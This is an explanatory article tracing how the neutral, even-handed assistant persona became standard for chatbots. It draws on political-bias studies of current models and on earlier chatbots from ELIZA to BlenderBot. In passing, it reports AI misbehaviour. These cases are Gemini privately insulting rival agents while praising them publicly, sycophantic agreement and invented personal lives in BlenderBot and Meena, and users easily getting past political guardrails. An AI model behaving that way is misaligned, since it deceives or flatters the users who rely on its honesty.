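# How the neutral assistant persona became the default for AI chatbots, and which alternatives were plausible

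## What a neutral assistant persona is

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous collections of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. These chatbots also talk in much the same way. If a user asks one "Should the minimum wage be raised?", it will usually give the arguments for and against, mention some research, and let the user decide.

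That way of talking belongs to a persona, the character a chatbot presents through its manner, its stated views, and what it will and will not do. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training methods, defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Someone can write stiffly at work and loosely to friends and still have one persona under this definition, provided the situation accounts for the difference. A neutral assistant persona is even-handed on contested questions, supports factual claims with evidence and keeps a restrained, professional manner. Language models can talk in many other ways because of how companies build them.

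### How a text predictor acquires one voice

Developers first train a model to continue text, such as a news article, a computer program or a forum argument, by predicting what comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why this training produces a mimic. They gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, a former colleague who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Similarly, continuing a politician's speech requires some representation of the politician, and continuing a forum thread requires one of everyone arguing in it.

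So a base model has no fixed opinion on the minimum wage and no fixed way of speaking. If it is given the first lines of a union leaflet, it will most likely write more of the leaflet, and if it is given a restaurant association's press release, it will continue in that voice. If it is given only a question about the minimum wage, it may answer, or it may write a second question, as if the first had come from an exam paper.

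Developers get an assistant from a base model by formatting text as a dialogue between a user and a character named "Assistant". They put the user's request in the user's part and let the model write the Assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues point out that this already yields a rudimentary assistant, although the model is still only predicting text. Post-training, a later stage of training, turns the base model into an assistant with a stable persona. Developers run the model on many such dialogues and adjust its parameters to make the replies they prefer more probable, sometimes with human raters supplying the preferences.

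In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default character of three openly available models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They instructed each model to play 275 roles and compared its internal activity in each role with its activity when it had no role to play. The ordinary assistant was close to roles such as generalist, interpreter and synthesizer, and far from fool, zealot, poet and pirate. When they repeated the exercise with personality traits, "calm" and "methodical" were among the nearest to Google's model, and "flippant" was among the furthest from the other two. But emotional conversations, or persistent questions about the model's own workings, could pull a model away from its usual character, and Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers the model to that character.

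A company can also shape the voice without further training by using a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company, or a developer using its model, places before the conversation. The RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* says that prompting a model to play a character works surprisingly well but is not stable, while training puts the traits into the model itself. Anthropic uses both methods. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes putting instructions on political balance into Claude's system prompt, which Anthropic admits is not foolproof, and rewarding the model during training for answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait is that a reader should be unable to identify Claude as either conservative or liberal.

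The neutral persona is a default, meaning it is how a chatbot behaves when neither the user nor the developer has asked for anything different. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the models to "assume an objective point of view" but let users and developers override this. Anthropic likewise allows developers who build on Claude to configure other values and perspectives. A trade union could put a chatbot on its website that argues for a higher minimum wage, and a restaurant lobby could use the same model to argue against one. OpenAI revised its document a year later and kept both the default and the override. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may now take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz (2026)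 compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with user-level principles still open to explicit override. What needs explaining is therefore why companies chose neutrality as the starting point when they knew their models could start elsewhere.

### Three parts that come apart

The definition of the neutral persona combines three things that people tend to confuse because today's chatbots usually have all three, though each can exist without the others.

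Even-handedness means treating the sides of a contested question with equal care, both in what the chatbot presents and in the help it gives. If one user wants an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another wants an essay against it, the two essays should be equally good. Anthropic tests for this with pairs of opposed requests, and a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. But an even-handed answer can still be slangy and unsourced: "Raise the minimum wage and the guy scrubbing pots can finally pay rent. Raise it too much and his boss buys a bigger dishwasher. Both camps have a point, pal."

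Support by evidence can also occur without the other features of neutrality, as in a well-footnoted polemic. A chatbot might reply, "Of course it should, and only a cheapskate would say otherwise. Here are four studies that found no job losses," and link to all four. The studies could be real and accurately summarised even if the answer left out every study that did find job losses.

A reply can be calm in tone and still take a side, as this one does: "The minimum wage should be raised. This is the appropriate policy, and the objections to it are without merit." It is composed but one-sided, and it offers no evidence. This combination is perhaps the most likely to mislead, since readers often mistake a level tone for balanced judgement. A restrained assistant can also be warm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes the default conversational style as "warm,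 empathetic, and helpful", and an assistant can be all of these without telling users how to vote.

The companies' practice supports this division. OpenAI gave conversational style its own heading in that edition. Constantin reports that when OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026, it dropped most of the style rules but kept the instruction to be objective. OpenAI also treats sourcing separately. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* excluded behaviour tied to web search from its tests, because separate systems find and select the sources.

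Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for political even-handedness, 97 per cent, in Anthropic's comparison of six models. The same model took part in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which several AI systems work on weekly challenges. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) reports that it called two competitors "smug bastards" in its private log there and wrote that it would "get them", then congratulated them in the public chat. Anthropic's comparison used single short prompts, while the AI Village involved months of unsupervised work, so the contrast proves little about how Gemini treats an ordinary user. It does suggest that a model can be balanced on political questions without being even-tempered.

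Separating these parts matters for the history because a single cause may explain only one of them. For example, fear of being caught in a factual error could plausibly explain why a chatbot cites sources, but it does little to explain why it sounds like a consultant.

### Refusal, centrism and flattery

A neutral answer to the minimum-wage question might be: "A higher minimum wage would raise pay for many low-wage workers, and supporters argue that full-time work should cover a decent living. Opponents warn that some employers would cut jobs or hours, or raise prices. Estimates of those losses from past increases vary, and the size of the increase matters. Here are two studies that reach different conclusions. How to weigh better pay against lost jobs is partly a question of values."

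In its October 2025 document, OpenAI gave a similar model answer as an example of objectivity, for the question of whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The answer presents revenue and fairness as arguments in favor, then discouraged investment and capital flight as arguments against, and ends with the statement that the decision involves a balance of goals. It has only two of the three parts because it cites nothing, although OpenAI asks for citations "when appropriate" in the same passage.

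Three other kinds of answer can pass for neutral, or at least cautious. The plainest is the refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss political topics." It takes no side, but it doesn't help a user who wanted to think the question through. OpenAI even listed "refusal to engage with controversial topics" among the ways a model could steer people. A model can decline to give a personal opinion without refusing to help. Asked whether it believes in affirmative action, it may reply that it has no opinion and offer to lay out the arguments, which OpenAI counts as a good answer. Anthropic scores refusals separately from even-handedness. In its test, Meta's Llama 4 refused 9 per cent of requests, the highest rate of any model, and scored only 66 per cent for even-handedness. Since it answered about nine in ten requests, much of the shortfall must have come from the answers it gave.

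A centrist chatbot would reply, "Yes, but modestly. Raise it in line with inflation and phase the increase in for small firms." This sounds moderate, and many people would agree with it, but it is still an opinion. A campaigner for a much higher wage and an economist who would abolish the minimum wage would both reject it. Anthropic's list of traits rules out such a reply by having Claude discuss the perspectives on controversial topics "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". The trait about being identifiable as neither conservative nor liberal would not rule it out, since a committed centrist also fits that description.

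A neutral assistant still takes sides on some questions. OpenAI asked its models to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence behind it, and to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The right answer to a question like "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" was yes, and a survey of perspectives counted as a failure. Someone has to decide which questions are contested, and that decision is not neutral. It can be awkward when a question is partly factual and partly moral. On the minimum wage, the rule is to follow the evidence about what happens to jobs and pay, but to take no stance on whose losses count for how much.

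Sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear, is harder to spot because each answer can pass for a sincere opinion until someone compares it with others. Suppose a user mentions working double shifts at a burger restaurant and then asks the question. A sycophantic chatbot answers, "You're absolutely right to be angry. It's far too low, and raising it is just common sense." If the next user says that she owns the restaurant, the same chatbot tells her, "You clearly understand business. Another increase would be reckless." A neutral chatbot might choose different examples for the worker and the owner, but it would balance the arguments the same way for both. Under OpenAI's October 2026 document, as Constantin summarizes it, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, though it may take a side on request.

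### What a cause has to explain

Some people attribute the neutral persona to the researchers who first wrote down what an assistant should be like, and others to the human raters whose preferences shaped the training. Others give more commercial reasons, such as business customers and embarrassing scandals, or more political ones, such as lawsuits, regulators and government purchasing. Most of these explanations are probably partly true, which makes them hard to rank.

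A satisfactory explanation has to show why companies settled on this persona rather than another. A wish to avoid offence is not enough, because refusing every political question would serve that wish just as well. The explanation also has to show why nearly every company made the same choice, when their founders, investors and home countries differ so much, and why the pattern took hold from about 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. A permanent fact about people, such as their dislike of being lectured, cannot explain that timing by itself.

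The first test for each candidate cause is whether it came before the persona. Some plausible candidates fail it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours, dates from May 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. The political traits that Anthropic has published go back only to early 2024. Documents this late may have helped to keep the persona in place, but they cannot have created it.

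A second check is to look for companies that faced the same cause and acted differently. If the theory is that regulation produces neutral chatbots, an opinionated chatbot from a firm under the same regulator counts against it. One such firm shows only that regulation was not enough by itself, and regulation may still have had some influence.

The last test is what the companies wrote at the time, which is better evidence than what their executives remembered later. It is still biased, because a company is more likely to say that it values fairness than that a large customer complained. Technical papers written before the subject became controversial therefore deserve more trust than announcements made during a dispute.

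Companies copy each other, which complicates all three tests. Pillay reports that several Chinese models were trained partly on Claude's outputs, and that Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered "I am Claude" when several users asked what it was. A developer that trains a model on a rival's answers can give it the rival's manner without having faced the pressures that produced that manner. Twenty similar chatbots may therefore provide far fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence.

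## How alike today's chatbots are

If chatbot makers copy one another, their products should closely resemble each other. They do in manner, but it is harder to judge how similar they are on politics, because one company's models can rank as the most balanced in one test and the most slanted in another.

### Manner

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared the manner of nine models by making them choose between traits. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Arcee, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In each of 10,256 rounds per model, a system prompt offered the model two traits from a list of 144, such as "methodical" and "poetic", and told it to adopt one for the coming conversation without revealing which. A separate model, GLM-4.5 Air, read the reply and judged which trait the first had picked. This method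 avoids relying on models' descriptions of themselves or on personality tests written for people, which may measure something else in a machine.

Krishna and colleagues scored the traits with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A trait gains points when a model chooses it over another and loses points when the model passes it over, and a score of 1000 is neutral. These scores rank all 144 traits for each model. They then compared each pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 36 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.636, for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Arcee's Trinity, to 0.906, for the Claude and GPT models.

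The models agreed most on the traits at the top of their lists, such as "systematic" and "analytical". A top trait's rank typically varied by about 9 places from model to model, compared with 16 places at the bottom and more than 22 in the middle. The models differed most on traits like "poetic" and "playful", which they express only sometimes. All nine ranked "foolish" and "sycophantic" among their last fifteen. But these rankings reflect preferences about words, so a model that never picks "sycophantic" from a list may still agree too readily with its users.

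Rankings also don't show how strong a preference is. All nine models favoured assistant-like traits over creative ones, but the preference was mild in the models from Mistral, xAI and Alibaba, where creative traits scored not far below the average of 1000. In GPT-5.1, creative traits averaged 757. On the standard chess scale, a player rated 757 would beat one rated 1000 about one time in five.

OpenAI's models moved towards this common manner within a few versions. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "structured" rose from 9th place to 1st and "patient" from 79th to 17th, while "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. The two models' rankings correlate at 0.831, which is lower than the correlation between GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Krishna and colleagues think the two GPT models very likely share a base model. If so, the change came from later training, and OpenAI could have made a different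 one.

These figures come from one model judging single replies, and for most companies the researchers tested a smaller, cheaper version. A different judge might find larger differences between the chatbots, and so might a user forty messages into a conversation. But the mean correlation was 0.763, so the error would have to be large for the chatbots not to resemble each other at all.

### Evidence

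Most chatbots will produce sources for a factual claim, but that doesn't mean the sources are good. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluation group Forum AI judges them. Its experts sort each citation into one of six types (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal), flag outlets under state control, and combine the type and the flag into a score from 0 to 100. Two specialists who applied these rules separately agreed well on the type of source.

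In May 2026 Forum AI reported on how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok answered more than 3,100 news questions. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. One of these faults was enough for an answer to fail, so the figure does not measure bad sourcing alone. Nearly 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error, and almost 52 per cent of Grok's did.

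### Political balance

Ahead of Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology tested six models on writing tasks that voters might give them. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used 97 policy proposals from online voter guides and ten that the team added. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 tasks, including opinion pieces, speeches and social media captions, and worded every request in neutral, favourable and unfavourable ways. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the 148,302 responses to show whether each model tended to support a proposal, oppose it or balance the arguments. The researchers had not yet finished checking this sorting against human readers' judgments.

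Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral behaved much alike. OpenAI's model gave balanced responses more often than the rest. On 77 of the 107 proposals, at least half of its responses to neutral requests favoured neither side, compared with nine proposals for Grok. Grok also differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. For example, on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), it averaged +1.2 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged roughly zero.

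The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though few people would support both. They mostly wrote in favor of whatever proposal the user gave them. The wording encouraged this, since a "neutral" request could be "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". Grok's scores were against the first proposal (−0.46) and strongly for the second (+1.92), which looks much more like a consistent position.

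Bastiaan Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics (*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, but the gaps between parties were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero, so even a model that wrote perfectly balanced text would be closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers.

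The Washington Post got a much more lopsided result in June 2026. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models political questions from an earlier academic study and noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek, 43 for Claude, 40 for Grok and 7 for Gemini. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, reached 50 per cent. Gemini gave both sides in all its remaining answers and was the only model to offer an argument for conquering foreign territory.

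Schaul had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a 14-year-old's reading level. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, repeated the test on two of the models and removed these restrictions one at a time. Finally, it dropped questions where one side's supposed position had little support among its own voters, such as the one about conquest. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell at each step.

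| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

One instruction was not to give "the essay" a title. In the replication, the word "essay" alone seemed to make the models slightly more likely to argue a single case, though the effect was within the margin of error.

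The format thus accounts for most of the one-sidedness, but not all of the slant. When other AI models rescored the answers from the final row for their overall leaning, they placed 67 per cent of GPT-5.5's at least somewhat left of centre, nearly all of them moderately so, compared with 16 per cent of Claude's. The word limit also doesn't fully excuse one-sided answers, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time. A tight limit may be a fair test of how much a model prioritises balance when it has to leave something out.

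The companies' own measurements are more favourable. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers and deducted marks for stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, amplifying the user's anger, dismissing the user's view or refusing without good reason. By this standard GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than its predecessors. All the models showed more bias on emotional questions, and more on angry liberal questions than on angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but that figure is low mainly because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics.

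In November 2025, Anthropic compared chatbots on 1,350 pairs of opposed requests, using a Claude model as the grader. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness and Anthropic's own two models scored 95 and 94, all slightly behind Gemini, while GPT-5 scored 89. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but did so in only 46 per cent of its responses. A model can therefore score very well by arguing only one side in each essay, as long as the two essays are equally good.

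The choice of grader also affects the results somewhat. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and its grades differed most from the original ones for Meta's Llama 4. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as fair when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

By October 2026 Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99 per cent for its three newest models. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many prompt pairs or which grader Anthropic had used (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site ran a small test with graders from other companies, which judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on at least 34 of 36 pairs. That result is consistent with a score of 99 per cent, but also with a noticeably lower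 one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, also in the test, did worse on one pair that the site repeated, declining to write to a neighbour on behalf of Republicans seven times in ten and on behalf of Democrats once.

### Neutrality as a layer of the product

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American congressional and governors' races, three times per race. It told them, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The models could search the web. Convovo sent the questions through the API, which developers use to build a company's model into their own products.

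GPT and Grok favoured opposite parties in their midterm picks. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？*, used Convovo's published data to count how often each model named a Democrat or a Republican. GPT named the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 such answers (97.4 per cent), and Grok named the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (91.7 per cent). These figures leave out refusals, which were common. Of all 1,437 answers from each model, about three-quarters of GPT's recommended a Democrat and two-thirds of Grok's a Republican. The district's politics made little difference to GPT, which chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

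When the researchers put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both declined to answer. OpenAI cited this in its defence, saying that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. That is reasonable as far as ChatGPT's users are concerned, but it implies that some of the neutrality comes from the app rather than the model. A company can add a system prompt and other controls that outsiders can't see to its own app, while developers using the API start with fewer of these controls. If a developer built a voting guide on GPT-6.1 Sol without adding safeguards, its users could encounter the preference that ChatGPT's users don't see.

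The preference seems to have a different source in each model. Parikh reran 30 races with web search off and the candidates' names and parties supplied. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, whereas Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a later run of all 479 races, Grok refused every time in 441 races and GPT in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference comes from the trained model and Grok's from what it looks up. With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers and posts from X in 41 per cent, while GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The evidence for Grok is weaker than it looks, because the rerun changed both the search setting and the information in the question. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of extra text that the researchers hadn't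 written and couldn't read.

Users can easily get past the outer layer. With simple prompts, Parikh later got recommendations from both apps that largely matched the API's. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports similar results from political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Most had guardrails against taking sides, but these were easy to get around in all except Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Some models are balanced even without an outer layer. In the LessWrong replication, Claude gave both sides of every live political debate with no system prompt, so the habit must come from training.

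The history of the persona may therefore need separate explanations for the app and the model. A company can rewrite an app's instructions within days of an embarrassing headline. Changing the preferences a model shows when forced to choose takes further training, and the company may not notice those preferences until an outsider tests for them.

### Why the tests disagree

OpenAI's models were the most balanced of six in the Swedish test, the most slanted of six in the Post's, and fifth of six in Anthropic's. In Convovo's test, they almost always chose Democrats. The results differ partly because the tests covered different model versions and countries, but mostly because they measured different things.

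The same chatbot can seem balanced on one test and left-wing on another. Suppose a chatbot sets out both sides when a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, writes equally rousing essays for a union and a restaurant lobby, and says yes when someone insists on a yes or a no. Schaul, who looked for arguments from both sides, would call it balanced, and so would Anthropic, which compares the two essays. A forced-choice test like Convovo's would record a left-wing preference. If a chatbot refused all three requests, the forced-choice test would reveal nothing about its preference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic would mark it down.

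Questionnaires also force models to give an opinion, and they tend to reveal a political lean where writing tasks do not. Researchers in Denmark gave several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, a quiz that matches voters with candidates. All the models scored at the centre or to the left of it, according to *Researchers* (2026), a news item from the University of Copenhagen. Forced answers are informative because a preference that doesn't show in a balanced essay could still affect which facts the model mentions first. But they are a poor guide to what most users will read, since few users forbid a chatbot to hedge.

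The academics whose questions the Post borrowed had also measured readers' impressions, showing answers from 24 models to more than 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw it. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers, adds that readers in 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing. A year later Grok was the conservative exception in Sweden and recommended Republicans in the midterms, although in the Post's test it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. Claims about a chatbot's politics should therefore specify the version and the test.

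Goldfarb and colleagues suggest judging the request and the answer together. Their experts first classify the user's request. If the user asked for one side of an argument, a one-sided answer counts as neutral and a refusal counts as a failure. If the user asked what ought to happen, the answer should present the positions without steering. If the question has a false premise, the answer should correct it without overcorrecting. On this view, the Post and Anthropic do not contradict each other, because they tested different kinds of request.

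Convovo's question is harder to classify. It is about what a voter ought to do, which calls for balance, but it also includes a direct order to take a side. Under the rule for such orders, the refusal that OpenAI presents as objective might count as a failure. Even where the rules are clear, specialists don't always agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two of them scored 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way the failed answers leaned. The second score was slightly below the minimum that Goldfarb and colleagues had set.

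## What chatbots before 2021 were built to do

Before 2021, developers rarely tested whether a chatbot was even-handed. They cared more about whether it could pass for a person, how long users kept talking to it, or whether it completed a task. The first two aims encouraged personas with opinions, hobbies and invented lives. Only task-oriented chatbots came close to neutrality, mostly by changing the subject.

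### Passing for a person

One of the first chatbots took no sides because it had no knowledge on which to base an opinion. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that rearranged whatever its user typed. It scanned each sentence for keywords, each with its own templates. For "It seems that you hate me", one template matched "you" followed later by "me" and split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program then dropped the first part and put the third into a stock phrase to print "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU". If the user left out "me", this template failed and the program tried another. If it found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

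The keywords and templates formed a script, which Weizenbaum kept separate from the program. A different script produced a different character, much as a different system prompt can today. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of restoring and running the original code, describes the best-known script, DOCTOR, as a caricature of a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects a patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA could therefore respond on any topic without taking a position. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user complains, "You don't argue with me," and ELIZA replies, "WHY DO YOU THINK I DON'T ARGUE WITH YOU".

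*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists ELIZA among early programs designed to pass the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues instead that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people mistake such programs for artificial intelligence. It also argues that a copy by another programmer, Bernie Cosell, spread across the early internet and encouraged that mistake.

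Later developers did try to imitate people. In 1972 Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, created PARRY to simulate a person with paranoid schizophrenia. The engineering society ASME calls it the first chatbot to pass a variation of the Turing Test. Suspicion and abrupt changes of subject are believable in a paranoid patient, so the persona probably hid some of the program's mistakes, as the therapist persona had hidden ELIZA's. A.L.I.C.E., which Richard Wallace launched in 1995, used hand-written rules in an open format, so people around the world could add their own.

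The Loebner Prize, a regular contest based on the Turing Test, rewarded the chatbot that judges found most human. The chatbot Mitsuku won it five times. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that entrants in such contests often avoided detection by being strategically vague. Answering a question about the minimum wage with four balanced paragraphs and two references would have immediately shown judges that the entrant was a program.

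### Keeping people talking

Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion designed to form lasting emotional bonds with users. Its main measure of success was conversation turns per session, the average number of turns before a conversation ended. Zhou and colleagues describe chatting as a series of decisions. At each turn, the system assesses the conversation, chooses a reply or one of its skills, such as playing music or comforting the user, and receives a reward based on the user's response. The developers looked for the choices that would produce the most turns on average.

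A chatbot can easily prolong a single conversation with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few users come back for more of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged conversation length over millions of users, typically for one to six months.

The goal of longer conversations influenced even XiaoIce's comments on photographs. The developers graded example comments from 0 to 2, separating good comments from acceptable ones by how often users had followed them up. For a picture of someone pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, "Leaning tower of Pisa" scored 1 and "Should I help hold it?" scored 2. Another part of the system used signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "go on", as a cue to change the topic.

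Microsoft also used data to choose the personality. It sorted millions of users by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying and similar behaviour, and found that most of the well-behaved ones were young women. It therefore made the Chinese XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate" and had a sense of humour. XiaoIce had strong tastes but avoided awkward questions. In the conversations that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, it claims to love every song by the singer Ashin, but when asked whether it has ever been in love, it says that is "my little secret".

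The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 turns per session, and the sixth version, released in July 2018, averaged 23. Zhou and colleagues give figures of 1 to 3 turns for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between people. The lower figure for people shows that turn count is a poor measure of quality, since a short conversation in which a friend gives good advice scores low. The longest XiaoIce session ran for 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours. Microsoft limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health.

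The user numbers are less certain. Zhou and colleagues report 660 million "active users", by which they mean subscribers, and say that XiaoIce already had 500 million in August 2017. But *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, published in January 2018, reports more than 100 million unique users. Even the lower number would make XiaoIce a very popular chatbot with a persona that was clearly not neutral.

### Scores for small talk

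In 2020 Google and Facebook each introduced a chatbot based on a large neural network and had crowd workers judge its conversations. Google trained its chatbot, Meena, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, solely to predict the next word of a reply. Adiwardana and colleagues then asked raters whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. They scored Meena by averaging the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

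The researchers included the question about specificity to catch evasive replies. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both. To show the need for the question, they made a dummy chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70 per cent of its replies sensible and none specific. DialoGPT, a real chatbot from Microsoft, scored only 62 per cent for sensible replies.

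Meena scored 79 per cent, against 86 per cent for people and 56 per cent for Mitsuku. XiaoIce scored only 31 per cent, but the testers used a limited version and often shared one account, which interfered with its memory of users. Its developers had also optimised it for long-term engagement rather than this score.

The example reply about tennis expresses an enthusiasm that no program has, so this scoring method rewarded invented preferences as long as they fitted the conversation. When the researchers asked Meena why it liked the ocean, it said in one candidate reply that it had moved to Hawaii a year ago and was going to college for marine biology. If Meena had said instead that it was a program and had never seen the ocean, the reply would have earned no extra points for honesty.

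*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) presented Facebook's first BlenderBot three months later. Raters compared two conversations and answered either "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" or "Which speaker sounds more human?" BlenderBot beat Meena by 75 per cent to 25 on the first question and 65 to 35 on the second. Its developers had trained it on conversations in which crowd workers played assigned characters, comforted each other or discussed topics from Wikipedia. They also gave BlenderBot a two-sentence character for each conversation. One character in the training material had a son on the local football team and designed video games for a living.

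BlenderBot tended to agree with people. If a user mentioned having a dog, it would often claim to have one too, or to like the same bands as the user. Roller and colleagues acknowledge that this can be engaging and that their test was unlikely to penalise it.

Knowledge mattered less. A version of BlenderBot that consulted Wikipedia beat Meena by only 61 to 39 on the question about a long conversation. Roller and colleagues think it sometimes used facts wrongly or unnecessarily. The test also gave it few chances to use facts well, because the conversations began with "Hi!" and mostly stayed on light topics. The result therefore shows only that a chatbot needed little factual knowledge to win at small talk.

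Within months, Facebook's researchers had shifted from trying to make BlenderBot more engaging to seeking models that were equally engaging but safer. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (October 2020) describes this work.

### Completing tasks

People used Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa to set alarms, check the weather and look up facts, so a long conversation often meant something had gone wrong. But users also asked these assistants personal questions, and the companies employed writers to script the answers. In Microsoft's *What did we get ourselves into?*, the head of Cortana's writing team recalls questions ranging from "What do you think about cheese?" to "Is there a god?" The team gave Cortana make-believe opinions, likes and dislikes. According to Microsoft's *Why Cortana's awesome and she knows it*, when a user asked Cortana whether it was a girl,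 it replied, "No, but I'm awesome like a girl."

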